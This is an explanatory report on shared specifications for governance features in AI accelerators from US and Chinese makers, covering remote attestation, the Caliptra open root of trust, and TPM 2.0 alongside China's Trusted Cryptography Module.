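# Common technical specifications for governance features in AI chips from rival makers

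## Chip governance features and what a common specification would fix

A governance feature in an AI chip is a function of the chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs it) that lets an outside party check or limit where the chip is and what its owner does with it. A common technical specification would be a published document that defines how these features must behave, in enough detail for competing companies to build compatible versions. Many of the parts already exist as standards for ordinary computer security. The hardest case is a specification shared by the United States and China, because each country has its own chip makers and reasons to doubt the other's products.

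The chips covered here are accelerators, which do the heavy arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and some makers call theirs neural processing units (NPUs). In the United States, Nvidia sells by far the most, AMD and Intel compete with it, and Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres. In China, Huawei leads with its Ascend line, and smaller makers include Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads.

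*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 figure that accelerators are less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced, so rules aimed at them don't affect nearly all other electronics. But accelerators are hard to track after sale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI could tie 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company, but had identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of them, in a search limited to large sites.

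Proposed governance features fall into a few families. In a location check, the chip exchanges timed messages with servers at known places, and the delay sets an upper limit on its distance from them. A workload report gives outsiders a statement they can check about the work a chip has done, such as the amount of computation in a training run. A usage limit makes the chip slow down, stop, or refuse to connect to more than a set number of other chips unless a condition is met, such as having a valid licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 mechanisms, though some, such as cloud billing records, need no change to the chip.

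Features inside the chip all depend on an outsider knowing which chip sent a message and what firmware that chip was running at the time.

### How a chip answers a challenge

Suppose inspectors in one country want to know whether an accelerator in a foreign data centre runs version 7 of its firmware, the version that contains a location check. They cannot see the chip and can only exchange messages with it.

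Two cryptographic tools make this possible. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash, so the hash serves as the file's fingerprint. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key, which stays secret, to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature fits that message and was made with the private key.

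The exchange then runs as follows.

1. At the factory, the maker gives the chip a private key and a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to chip number 1234. The maker signs this certificate with a factory key, and signs a further certificate for the factory key with its own root key. The result is a certificate chain. The inspectors need to hold only one thing in advance, the maker's public root key.
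2. When the chip starts, a small fixed part of it computes the hash of the firmware *F* before running it, and stores the result, *m* = H(*F*). This number is the measurement. The small fixed part is the root of trust, so called because everything else relies on it and nothing on the chip checks it in turn.
3. The inspectors send a fresh random number *n*, the challenge.
4. The chip sends back *m*, a signature over *n* and *m* together, and its certificate chain. This reply is the attestation.
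5. The inspectors, in the role of verifier, check that the chain leads to the maker's root key, that the signature fits *n* and *m*, and that *m* equals the reference value, the published hash of version 7.

If the data centre had loaded altered firmware, *m* would not match the reference value. A recording of an old reply would contain the wrong *n*. A laptop used in place of the accelerator would not have a private key with a matching certificate.

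Each check also depends on an assumption: that the private key exists nowhere outside the chip, that the root of trust stores the true hash, and that somebody has examined version 7 and found that it does what its publisher claims. A valid signature proves that a holder of the key signed the number *m*, but whether *m* describes the firmware actually running depends on how the maker built the chip.

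### The 2024 proposal to reuse existing security functions

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was an early statement that features chip companies developed for commercial reasons could also serve governance. Its main point is that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the functions needed. Apple uses these functions to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and game companies use them to catch cheats.

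CNAS proposed two uses. In verification, the chip's user makes a claim about a computation, such as its size or the dataset it used, and a protected area of the chip that the user cannot tamper with backs up the claim without revealing the data. An operating licence ties the chip's functioning to a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. CNAS also sketched a security module for every high-performance data-centre chip, which would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and its licence, if the rules required one, was current. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop this, with most of the work going into tamper resistance.

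The claim about existing functions is truer of some features than others. Identity and attestation are already commercial products, but metering is much further off. Ansari rates on-chip counting of computation as still requiring research and development, which on the paper's scale means it is plausible but has no working prototype. CNAS said that even the commercial versions "need to be hardened", because their designers did not plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A state that owns the chips in its own data centres is such an attacker. The report therefore suggested starting with firmware updates, then moving to chips on which tampering leaves permanent traces for an inspector to find, and later to chips that resist tampering.

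CNAS also asked NIST, the US standards agency, to write technical standards and reference implementations for wide adoption by industry. A follow-up working paper, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), repeated the call and named two international standards bodies, the IEEE and ISO, as partners. Both documents proposed an American plan that would be extended to allies. The plan relied on a few allied countries' control of the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips, and it offered chip firms easier access to export markets as a reward. Neither the supply chain control nor the export reward affects a Chinese company that designs accelerators for Chinese customers and has them made in China.

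The proposed Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported AI chips. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual US defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it would make specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States use its Fleet Intelligence software.

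### Specification, implementation, conformity test and trust in the chip

People who call for a "standard" for such features can mean four different things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The specification is the written text. For the exchange above, it would require a device to return a signature over the challenge and the measurement, and it would set the format and algorithms. Rival companies can agree on all of this without building anything. An implementation is the circuits and firmware that one maker builds to meet the specification. Nvidia's and Huawei's implementations of the same specification could have no code in common.

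In a conformity test, a laboratory sends a sample chip a set of well-formed and malformed challenges and compares its replies with what the specification requires. Trusting a particular chip in a rack requires good reason to believe that it contains exactly what its maker declared and that nobody has altered it or copied its keys.

Chips from rival makers can interoperate fully even if one maker's chips can't be trusted. Suppose maker A in the United States and maker B in China build accelerators to the same specification, and a laboratory tests a sample of each and passes both. One verifier program can now handle chips from either maker. But if B's factory kept a copy of every private key, a data centre with those copies could run any firmware on B's chips while an ordinary server computed the replies, always including the measurement of the approved firmware. The verifier would find a valid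 certificate chain, a valid signature and a measurement that matched the reference value.

B could also hide the trick in the chip. The chip could report truthfully until it received a challenge beginning with a secret 128-bit pattern, and from then on always report the approved measurement. A laboratory sending a million random challenges a second for a year would make about 3 × 10¹³ attempts, against some 3 × 10³⁸ possible patterns. Its chance of hitting the right one would be roughly 1 in 10²⁵, so more random testing would not solve the problem.

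China has the same worry about maker A. Even if both makers are honest, neither can prove it by answering more challenges, because honest and dishonest chips send replies that look the same.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), on-chip verification would need familiar security features to be present on the chips, unusually secure, and used in particular ways. A common specification can require all three, but a rival would need separate evidence that the features are secure, and the same paper lists untrusted suppliers among the severe problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies a similar obstacle for location checks that use a secure processor beside the AI chip, which is the need to trust that other parties have not built in a way to extract the private keys.

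Treaty designers seem to consider on-chip verification insufficient by itself. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include on-chip verification, and all four also include on-site inspections. Ansari argues that the goal should be to make tampering evident, as the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency do, rather than impossible. On that view, attestation is one piece of evidence among several, and its worth depends on how well inspectors can examine the hardware behind it.

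### Why a common text is wanted, and the objections

Even if a common specification cannot supply trust, the most obvious reason to write one is that it saves work. If four authorities want to check chips from five makers, and each maker has its own protocol, every authority needs separate software for each maker, which comes to 20 pieces of work. With a common specification, each maker builds one implementation and each authority builds one verifier, for a total of nine. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that makers also benefit, because a single multilateral standard suits them better than several compliance lines for different governments.

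A common specification also avoids singling out one company. If only Nvidia had to include a feature, some buyers would have a reason to choose AMD or Huawei instead, and Nvidia would have a reason to oppose the requirement. O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about states, warning that companies will exploit differences between national rules.

For states that distrust each other, though, the best argument for a common specification is probably that both can read it. Their engineers can see what information a feature is supposed to send out, argue over it line by line, and write their own verifier without relying on the other side's software. This is a modest gain, and some proposals ask for much more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), for example, argues that the devices it describes would have to be fully open source and auditable before all parties could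 trust them, which means opening the implementation as well as the specification.

Engineers are likely to object that a common design can fail everywhere at once. An error in the protocol would affect every maker that followed it, and if the makers also shared code, an error in the code would affect them all too. Open publication helps by bringing more reviewers. The security module that CNAS described would also force owners to install corrected firmware, but no update can repair a fault in the part of the root of trust that the maker has fixed in silicon. A state that found such a fault first might well keep it secret and exploit it.

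Suspicion of backdoors has a precedent in the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip of the 1990s. Its sponsors presented it as a security device, but it contained a built-in way for government officials to read private data. CNAS's December 2024 paper cites it as the example to avoid. CNAS argues that governance features need neither secret monitoring nor a backdoor, since the user takes part in the verification and can see it happening. This is true of a well-designed feature, and an open specification would let anyone confirm that the required functions include no such access. But it would not reassure a buyer who suspects that the chip has functions the specification leaves out.

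Finally, owners could lose some control over the chips they have paid for. Location checks and workload reports reduce their privacy. A licence that someone else renews takes away more control, because the issuer can idle a data centre by not renewing it. A government would have to think hard before running hospitals or its armed forces on chips that need a foreign signature to keep working. A specification can define how a licence works without fixing whether the owner, the maker, a national regulator or a group of states issues it. That would make the specification easier to agree on, but governments would still have to settle the owners' main complaint, which is that someone else could control the licence.

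## Device identity and measured boot: the open root of trust Caliptra

A verifier who checks an attestation assumes that the chip's private key exists nowhere else and that the recorded measurement is true. Both assumptions depend on the root of trust, which chip makers have usually designed themselves and kept closed. Caliptra is an open alternative, a small block of circuitry that a designer places inside a larger chip, such as a GPU. It comes as a specification with the logic design and firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed it, and Microsoft's Russinovich helped announce it in October 2022 at a summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware.

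According to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an article in a chip-industry newsletter, Microsoft and Google seem to have wanted different roots of trust in their own and their suppliers' chips when the project began, and AMD tried to get its customers to agree on one design. The article predicted that both cloud companies would require Caliptra in the chips they buy. So American rivals have agreed on a shared implementation as well as a written specification, at least when their largest customers wanted one. Chinese makers that sell mainly at home face much less pressure of this kind from customers.

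### From a factory secret to a chain of keys

Caliptra follows DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a method from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. The chip calculates its keys from one secret number it holds and the hashes of the firmware it loads. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the version 2.1 specification, sets out the steps.

1. In the factory, the maker burns a random number, the Unique Device Secret, into fuses, a kind of memory that a chip can write only once. The fuses hold it in scrambled form, and only Caliptra's hardware is supposed to have the key to unscramble it.
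2. When the chip powers up, the hardware unscrambles the secret, derives a first key pair from it and erases the unscrambled copy. This key pair is the chip's permanent identity, IDevID. The maker signs a certificate for its public key during manufacture.
3. Caliptra derives a second key pair, LDevID, which also depends on random values that the owner can burn into the chip after delivery. IDevID signs the certificate for LDevID.
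4. Caliptra's ROM, the code that nobody can change after manufacture, computes the hash of the first piece of replaceable firmware, *F*₁. It combines this hash with the secret behind LDevID, *s*₀, to get a new secret: *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, H(*F*₁) ‖ state). The "state" includes whether debugging access is on and whose key approved the firmware. The chip derives a key pair from *s*₁, and LDevID signs a certificate that contains the new public key and the hash of *F*₁.
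5. *F*₁ repeats the process for the main firmware, *F*₂, so that *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, H(*F*₂)). It hands *s*₂ to the main firmware and withholds *s*₁.

HMAC is a hash function that takes a secret key as one of its inputs. Nobody can feasibly compute *s*₂ without *s*₁, or work backwards from *s*₂ to *s*₁.

If an attacker replaces *F*₂ with an altered version, the altered firmware receives a different secret and therefore a different key pair, whose certificate contains the altered firmware's hash. The altered firmware can still send the verifier false statements, but it cannot sign them with the approved firmware's key. Caliptra boots and completes the chain in less than 200 milliseconds, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025), and takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre of silicon.

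The rest of the accelerator also runs firmware, which would probably include any location check or workload counter. In the simpler of Caliptra's two arrangements, the accelerator's own start-up code hashes each piece of this firmware before running it and stores the hash in Caliptra. The ROM can store at most eight of these hashes before Caliptra's main firmware starts. If the accelerator sends more, it must disable attestation until the next full restart, because the record would be incomplete.

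Caliptra signs firmware measurements (hashes) that the surrounding chip calculates and sends to it. The CHIPS Alliance threat table includes manipulated measurements from the surrounding chip but leaves the countermeasure entry blank. A signed report about a governance feature is therefore only as reliable as the closed start-up code that hashed the feature's firmware.

### Versions 1.0 to 2.2

Later versions give Caliptra more control over how the surrounding chip starts. They also add post-quantum cryptography, because a large enough quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve signatures most devices use and forge device identities. From version 2.0, each certificate has both an elliptic-curve signature and one made with ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. The dates below come from the published specifications and CHIPS Alliance announcements (2025, 2026).

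| Version | Date | Main contents or additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | March 2024 (specification) | Identity, measurement, attestation, and a check that the owner approved the firmware |
| 2.0 | July 2025 (specification) | ML-DSA signatures; an optional subsystem that manages start-up and recovery for the whole chip |
| 2.1 | October 2025 (logic design) | ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on encryption keys; key management for storage drives |
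| 2.2 | On the programme of an October 2026 summit | Start-up over USB; broader testing of the logic design |

The subsystem matters most for governance features. It contains a second processor for the maker's own firmware, which Caliptra checks and measures before the processor runs it. Caliptra then authorises the other firmware that this processor fetches. This reduces reliance on measurements from the surrounding chip, though the maker still designs the rest of the accelerator and connects the subsystem to it.

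### Who controls the design

Anyone can submit code, attend the public meetings or build Caliptra into a product. A technical committee of the four founding companies makes the decisions, settling major issues by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's 2025 project slides, *Caliptra*. If each company has one vote, it takes two to block a major change.

The charter is somewhat more open than the current membership. Caliptra belongs to the CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project for open hardware. The charter (CHIPS Alliance, 2023) lets any member organisation nominate employees to the committee, but the existing voting members decide whom to admit, and developers outside the committee have no vote. The committee must approve any proposal to change the architecture, the start-up process or the security posture before anyone can merge the code (Whitehead and Trippel, *Caliptra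 Contributing Process*).

States that wanted a location check inside Caliptra would therefore have to persuade at least three of the four American companies, and they might not succeed. Bryan Kelly of Microsoft told SemiAnalysis that the founders wanted to keep Caliptra "very clean and lean", because extra functions weaken security hardware over time. Governance features would fit more naturally in the surrounding firmware, with Caliptra measuring them.

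Intel was not among the original backers, as TechRadar's *The next generation of compute hardware should be a lot more secure* noted at the launch. By August 2026 Intel had a speaker on a conference panel that covered Caliptra and was a Silver member of the CHIPS Alliance, though membership alone gives it no vote on the design.

Chinese organisations take part in the CHIPS Alliance but have no visible role in Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance's *Governance* lists board members from ISCAS, the software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and from VeriSilicon, a Shanghai chip-design company. The board can veto changes to Caliptra's charter. But the project's website, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, names eight companies in its wider community, none of them a mainland Chinese accelerator maker.

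### Whether a Chinese maker could use it

Caliptra's code has an Apache 2.0 licence, so a Chinese company can copy, change and sell the design without asking the founders. Using it would not give the founders control over the company's chips, because the chip's maker signs the Caliptra firmware and issues the identity certificates. Huawei, for example, would do both with its own keys.

Some of the engineering material is harder to get. Before manufacture, designers check for errors such as signals that pass unsafely between parts of a chip with different clocks. According to CHIPS Alliance's *CDC/RDC Constraint and Waiver Files*, the project cannot publish its settings for these checks because they depend on proprietary design tools. To get them, a company must sign non-disclosure agreements with Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia. A capable Chinese team could write its own settings, so the restriction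 adds work but probably wouldn't stop it.

The choice of algorithms is a bigger problem. Caliptra's threat model assumes that any algorithm without NIST approval provides no security, which, taken literally, includes China's national algorithms, SM2, SM3 and SM4. CHIPS Alliance also intends makers to adopt the reference code unmodified. The licence would allow a Chinese version with these algorithms, but it would be a separate design. Past reviews of the original would not cover the new parts, and the four founders control the Caliptra trademark. A specification for both countries would need to keep the layered method and leave the choice of algorithm open.

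### What the open design can prove

Because the code is public, an engineer in Beijing can search it for a hidden key or command without Nvidia's permission. The engineer still needs separate evidence that the finished silicon matches the code, and can learn little from the published design about how each maker handles the factory secrets.

Caliptra 2.1 allows three ways to create the device secret. The chip can use its own random number generator, the maker can supply a number from outside, or the chip can combine the two. A common specification could require internal generation, which leaves fewer chances to copy the secret, but a verifier would still have to trust the maker to have followed the rule. CHIPS Alliance tells makers to consider whether someone in the factory could leak the secret or put the same one into several chips, but its specification doesn't cover factory security.

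The owner's random values partly defend against this, because once they are burned in, someone who copied the factory secret before delivery can no longer calculate the LDevID key. The owner must register the new key in a way that an impostor cannot intercept, and should not rely on the factory identity alone when doing so. This protects a buyer from a dishonest supplier, but it protects a foreign inspector much less, since the owner is the party under inspection and might cooperate with the maker to obtain both secrets.

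Caliptra's protection against physical attacks is also limited. Its threat model covers attackers who measure or disturb the chip from outside, but not those who open the package. A state with a good laboratory could open the packages of chips in its own data centres.

An attacker may be able to infer a key from small variations in a chip's power use, without opening the package. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) describes outside analyses of Adams Bridge, the part of Caliptra that computes post-quantum signatures. Researchers at Florida Atlantic University published measurements of such an attack on the first release. Another researcher, Saarinen, read the logic code and found that the signing process was only partly protected. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) examines a defence that shuffles the order of calculations.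 The public code gives it only six random bits, enough for 64 different orders per layer. Outsiders could do the last two analyses only because the code was open.

OpenTitan, the other well-known open root of trust, is a complete security microcontroller that can sit beside the main processor as a separate chip. It ships in Chromebooks, as *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) notes. Its designers built in protections against physical attacks. In one part of the firmware, for example, the codes for true and false are 0x739 and 0x1d4, which differ in eight bits, so a single flipped bit cannot turn one into the other. Its technical committee members come from the British non-profit lowRISC, Google, Nuvoton and Giesecke & Devrient, and its *Technical Charter* requires steering committee members to accept a non-disclosure agreement. Inspectors could remove and examine a separate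 chip more easily than a block inside an accelerator. But CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can get around a separate root of trust, for instance by inserting a device between it and the rest of the machine. Caliptra's position inside the accelerator makes that much harder.

### One flaw in many products

Makers that use the same block also share its flaws. *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 of Caliptra's ROM. An attacker could alter firmware after the ROM had checked it and before the chip loaded it. The chip would then run the altered firmware while its attestations still contained the hash of the approved version, so a verifier could not detect the change by sending more challenges.

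The attack works only in the subsystem arrangement, and only if the attacker already controls the second processor's firmware and has access to memory that the maker left unprotected. The project rated the severity as medium, but the flaw is in the ROM, so it can't be removed from affected chips. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) records a flaw from June 2026 that is easier to fix. It was in Caliptra's main firmware and let the second processor's new firmware bypass verification during an update. Makers can correct that code, and verifiers can then stop accepting the old version's hash.

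Supporters of a shared design reply that it gets far more scrutiny than any one company's closed block. Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to assess an early version, and NCC Group published its assessment in *Public Report* (2023). Bryankel (2025), writing for Microsoft in *Caliptra 2.1*, adds that independent firms use mathematical methods to check each release and that the project publishes its tests.

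AI tools have strengthened the argument. MacDonald and colleagues built a system of AI agents that searches for bugs in roots of trust, and maintainers of Caliptra, OpenTitan and a third open project confirmed 64 of its findings as previously unknown security bugs. The total may include duplicates, and it includes missing precautions that are not exploitable by themselves. The maintainers of three root-of-trust code repositories now run the system on proposed changes. However, a hostile intelligence service can run similar tools on the same public code. In a test on 34 known Caliptra bugs, the system's best run found only 17, so a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe.

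For an arms-control agreement, using several root-of-trust designs instead of one lowers the risk that every chip is vulnerable at once, but gives a state that wants to cheat more chances to find a flaw. If each design has an independent 10 per cent chance of containing a serious hidden flaw, then with one shared design there is a 10 per cent chance that every chip is vulnerable. With four separate designs, that chance falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one design is vulnerable rises to 34 per cent. A state needs only one vulnerable design to cheat, provided it can get enough of those chips. Extra review of the shared design would lower its 10 per cent risk.

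The two countries could also share the specification and its tests but write their ROMs separately, keeping each as small as possible. A single coding error would then be less likely to undermine attestation on both sides, but inspectors would have to examine two pieces of permanent code.

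## TPM 2.0 and China's Trusted Cryptography Module

Caliptra leaves out China's national algorithms, but the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), an older and far more common security component, can accommodate them. A TPM, often a small chip on a computer's main circuit board, stores keys and records what software the computer has loaded. The TPM specification is written by the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the industry body that also created DICE. China has a counterpart, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). In 2015 China, Russia and the United States all voted to make TPM 2.0 an international standard, the closest case of rival states accepting one security specification. A TPM normally records what the host computer loads, not what runs inside an accelerator, so it is more a precedent for a governance specification than a ready-made part of one.

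### Registers, quotes and sealed keys

A TPM has a set of registers that hold hashes. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that record start-up. It can only hand the TPM a measurement, and the TPM then applies an update rule:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Suppose a server loads its start-up code, with measurement *m*₁, and then a driver for its accelerators, with measurement *m*₂. The register starts at zero. It holds *r*₁ = H(0 ‖ *m*₁) after the first update and *r*₂ = H(*r*₁ ‖ *m*₂) after the second. One register can summarise any number of files this way, and its final value depends on the order in which they load.

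If malicious software loads third, the TPM adds its measurement and the register changes to *r*₃. The malicious software can send further measurements, but if the hash function is sound, it cannot feasibly find one that turns *r*₃ back into *r*₂. The register returns to zero only after a restart.

A quote is the TPM's form of attestation, and it reports register values instead of a single measurement. Since *r*₂ alone reveals little, the computer also sends a log of everything it measured. The verifier runs the log through the update rule, checks that the result equals the signed value, and compares each measurement with its reference value. The log needs no separate protection, because an edited log would not produce the signed value.

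Sealing ties a key to the state of the machine. The TPM encrypts the key and decrypts it only when selected registers hold specified values. A data centre could seal the key that decrypts an AI model's weights, so that a server with altered start-up code could not read them. The operating licence that CNAS proposed could use sealing in the same way.

### Why TPM 1.2 did not suit China

TPM 1.2 became the international standard ISO/IEC 11889 in 2009. The standard defined the algorithms and key sizes (ISO/IEC 2009, catalogue entry). Registers held 160-bit hashes from SHA-1, an American function, and the signing keys used RSA. A maker could not replace SHA-1 with a Chinese hash function and still comply, because the register size and message format both depended on SHA-1.

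This was a legal problem in China as well as a technical one. Li and Liu (2015), in *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China*, described the rules of the time from the viewpoint of an independent testing laboratory in China. Any product whose core function was encryption (they gave TPM chips as an example) needed a certificate from the state cipher regulator before anyone could sell or use it there. To qualify, a chip had to implement China's own algorithms, and no foreign encryption product could lawfully be on the market. The rules did not seem to stop a certified chip from offering foreign algorithms as well.

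The TCM has the same main functions as the TPM but uses SM3 for hashing, SM2 for signatures and key exchange, and SM4 for encryption. Three documents define it. GM/T 0011 describes the platform as a whole and the functions that application software can call. The State Cryptography Administration first issued it in 2012, and the current version is *Trusted computing functionality and interface specification of cryptographic support platform* (2023). GM/T 0012 lists the commands that the module accepts. It takes many of its definitions from GB/T 29829, a national standard on the same subject as GM/T 0011.

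The organisations that drafted the 2012 text included Legend Holdings (the largest shareholder in the computer maker Lenovo), the PC makers Tongfang and Great Wall, the software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a Chinese military university. Lenovo has also had a seat on TCG's board, so some of the same companies have backed both specifications.

The TCM also uses the same basic mechanism as the TPM. The current GM/T 0012, the National Cryptography Administration's *Trusted computing interface specification of trusted cryptography module* (2020), has the TPM's rule for updating registers, a signed report of register values and a log that a verifier can replay. An engineer who understands one system could quickly learn the other, but a TPM 1.2 verifier could not check a TCM's report because the verifier did not support SM2 or SM3.

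### How TPM 2.0 made algorithms exchangeable

TPM 2.0 separates the commands from the algorithms. A command such as "sign this" or "update that register" includes a 16-bit number that identifies the algorithm to use, and TCG publishes the list of numbers. A design in which algorithms can change while the rest of the specification stays the same has algorithm agility. These entries come from the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023):

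| Function | Common choice outside China | China's national algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing | SHA-256 (0x000B) | SM3 (0x0012) |
| Encrypting data | AES (0x0006) | SM4 (0x0013) |
| Elliptic-curve signatures | ECDSA (0x0018) | SM2 (0x001B) |

The registry classes SHA-256, AES and ECDSA as "TCG Standard", which means that at least one TCG specification makes them mandatory. It classes the three Chinese algorithms only as "Assigned", which means that they have a number so other documents can refer to them unambiguously, but no TCG specification requires them. Camellia, a Japanese cipher, is also "Assigned".

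TCG adds algorithms to its list when its members need them. It doesn't analyse them, and it tells implementers to judge for themselves whether an algorithm is strong enough. This probably made it easier to include Chinese algorithms, since listing one implies no American endorsement. SM2, SM3 and SM4 were later added in much the same way to SPDM, the protocol that accelerators use for attestation.

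TPM 2.0 groups registers into banks because hashes from different functions cannot share a register. Each bank is a complete set of registers for one hash function, so a register is identified by its bank as well as its number. A TPM with two banks can record the same start-up twice, once with each hash function.

China's standard then moved closer to TPM 2.0. In the 2020 version of GM/T 0012, command names begin with TCM2_ where TPM 2.0 has TPM2_. The start-up command distinguishes a full reset, a restart and a wake-up from a saved state, just as TPM 2.0 does, and some internal settings also have the same names. The data formats may still differ, so engineers would have to compare the two standards field by field before expecting one program to control both kinds of module. Unlike TPM 2.0, which leaves many commands optional, the Chinese standard requires a TCM to support every command in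 its chapter on functions.

### One start-up, two unrelated records

In this example, a machine has a SHA-256 bank and an SM3 bank. Its first piece of firmware is a file containing only the letters "abc", and it loads a second file afterwards. Real firmware is far larger, but the procedure is the same.

| Step | SHA-256 bank | SM3 bank |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the first file | *m*₁ = ba7816bf… | *n*₁ = 66c7f0f4… |
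| Update the register | *r*₁ = SHA-256(0 ‖ *m*₁) | *s*₁ = SM3(0 ‖ *n*₁) |
| Measure the second file and update again | *r*₂ = SHA-256(*r*₁ ‖ *m*₂) | *s*₂ = SM3(*s*₁ ‖ *n*₂) |

SHA-256 and SM3 both produce 256 bits, but nobody can calculate *s*₂ from *r*₂. The only way to get *s*₂ is to hash the original files with SM3. If Nvidia published only SHA-256 reference values for its firmware, a Chinese verifier that accepted only SM3 would have nothing to compare a quote with, unless Nvidia handed over the files.

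Publishing every reference value twice, once with each country's hash algorithm, takes little effort, since a computer can hash a firmware file in seconds. Deciding whether to rely on the other country's algorithm is harder. If a Chinese agency knew a secret way to construct two different files with the same SM3 hash, it could submit a harmless file for approval and run the other one, and an American verifier would see an approved measurement. China could have the same fear about SHA-256, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but neither state can prove to the other that it has no such method.

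Cheating would be harder if the verifier required the expected values in both PCR banks, because a cheat would then need two files that collide under SHA-256 and SM3 at the same time. The chip must also sign twice, once with ECDSA and once with SM2, because if it signed only with SM2, someone who could forge SM2 signatures could invent the contents of both banks. Each signature needs its own key and certificate chain, so a chip that satisfies both countries needs two identities, more circuitry and more code for attackers to probe.

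Algorithm agility therefore gives rivals a shared set of commands without requiring either state to adopt the other's ciphers for its own computers. It doesn't give them a single way to check a chip, because the United States and China would each still write a profile listing the algorithms and commands it requires, issue or recognise its own certificates, and test products in its own laboratories. An inspector checking chips made only for the other country's profile would have to rely on that country's ciphers.

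### The votes in 2009 and 2015

National standards organisations voted on both TPM 1.2 and TPM 2.0 in a joint committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. It isn't clear how China voted on TPM 1.2 in 2009. The Trusted Computing Group (2009) announced the committee's acceptance without naming any countries.

The 2015 result is better documented. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015) lists 23 countries that voted in favour, among them China, Russia, the United States, Japan, France and the United Kingdom. Germany is not among them, but the list does not show whether it voted against or abstained.

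One country could not have blocked the standard. A draft needs the support of two thirds of the voting members that take part in the committee's work, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be negative, according to Security Magazine's *Microsoft Gets Office Open XML Defeat* (2007), which covers an earlier ballot in the same committee. With 23 votes in favour, it would have taken eight votes against to exceed the one-quarter limit.

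China gave up almost nothing by approving the specification, which limits what its approval shows. By 2015 the text already had places for SM2, SM3 and SM4, and a yes vote did not oblige China to admit foreign TPM chips or drop its own certification. For a governance specification, the vote still suggests that rivals can agree on a text when each keeps its own algorithms and its own control over what enters its market.

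In 2006 ISO members rejected an earlier Chinese proposal, WAPI, a security standard for wireless networks that used the cipher now known as SM4. China had kept the cipher secret until early that year. According to InformationWeek, some members also complained of intense lobbying, and the US-based group behind the existing Wi-Fi standard circulated detailed arguments against WAPI. With WAPI, China was asking other countries to accept a Chinese cipher in a competing standard, whereas TPM 2.0 made such ciphers optional in a standard that already had wide industry support.

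Companies from both countries have continued to work together on the specification. The Trusted Computing Group says that Huawei joined its board after the 2015 ballot, and that AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Lenovo already had seats. It also has a Greater China work group.

It's less clear how many of these chips China uses. The Trusted Computing Group says more than a billion devices worldwide use its technologies, but this includes technologies other than the TPM, and there is no separate figure for China. Figures for the TCM are also hard to find. The regulator's list had 1,322 certified products in 2015, but these included bank tokens, password keypads and network equipment. Li and Liu add that the rules did not affect software or firmware, which may have left room for TPMs that run as firmware inside a PC's main processor. There is good evidence that China accepted the text of TPM 2.0, but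 little about how many Chinese data centres could use it to answer a foreign verifier's challenge.

### Germany's objections

Germany, an American ally, submitted the most detailed opposition. In its comments of October 2014, it repeatedly asked for the draft to be withdrawn (*Template for comments and secretariat observations*, 2014).

Germany was most concerned about who controls the device. A TPM 2.0 has several hierarchies, which are families of keys, each with its own password or access rules. The platform hierarchy is for the computer's firmware, which comes from the manufacturer. Germany objected that firmware or the operating system could override the owner and even delete the owner's keys. It feared that government computers could come under "alien control". It also doubted that such machines would be compatible with the right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems,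 which Germany's constitutional court had recognised in 2008.

Since 2012, German policy had held that a TPM should be completely off when a computer is delivered and that only the owner should be able to switch it on. Under the draft, the TPM was on from the start, the owner could not switch it off completely, and the manufacturer decided whether the computer could disable use of the TPM.

Other objections concerned how much the draft left open. A TPM could comply without implementing most of the commands, including some that an owner might need to stay in control. Anonymous attestation, which lets a TPM prove that it is genuine without revealing which one it is, had become optional. The draft recommended but did not require RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits, and only "strongly discouraged" keys below 1,024 bits. It still allowed SHA-1, which cryptographers had known for years was weak.

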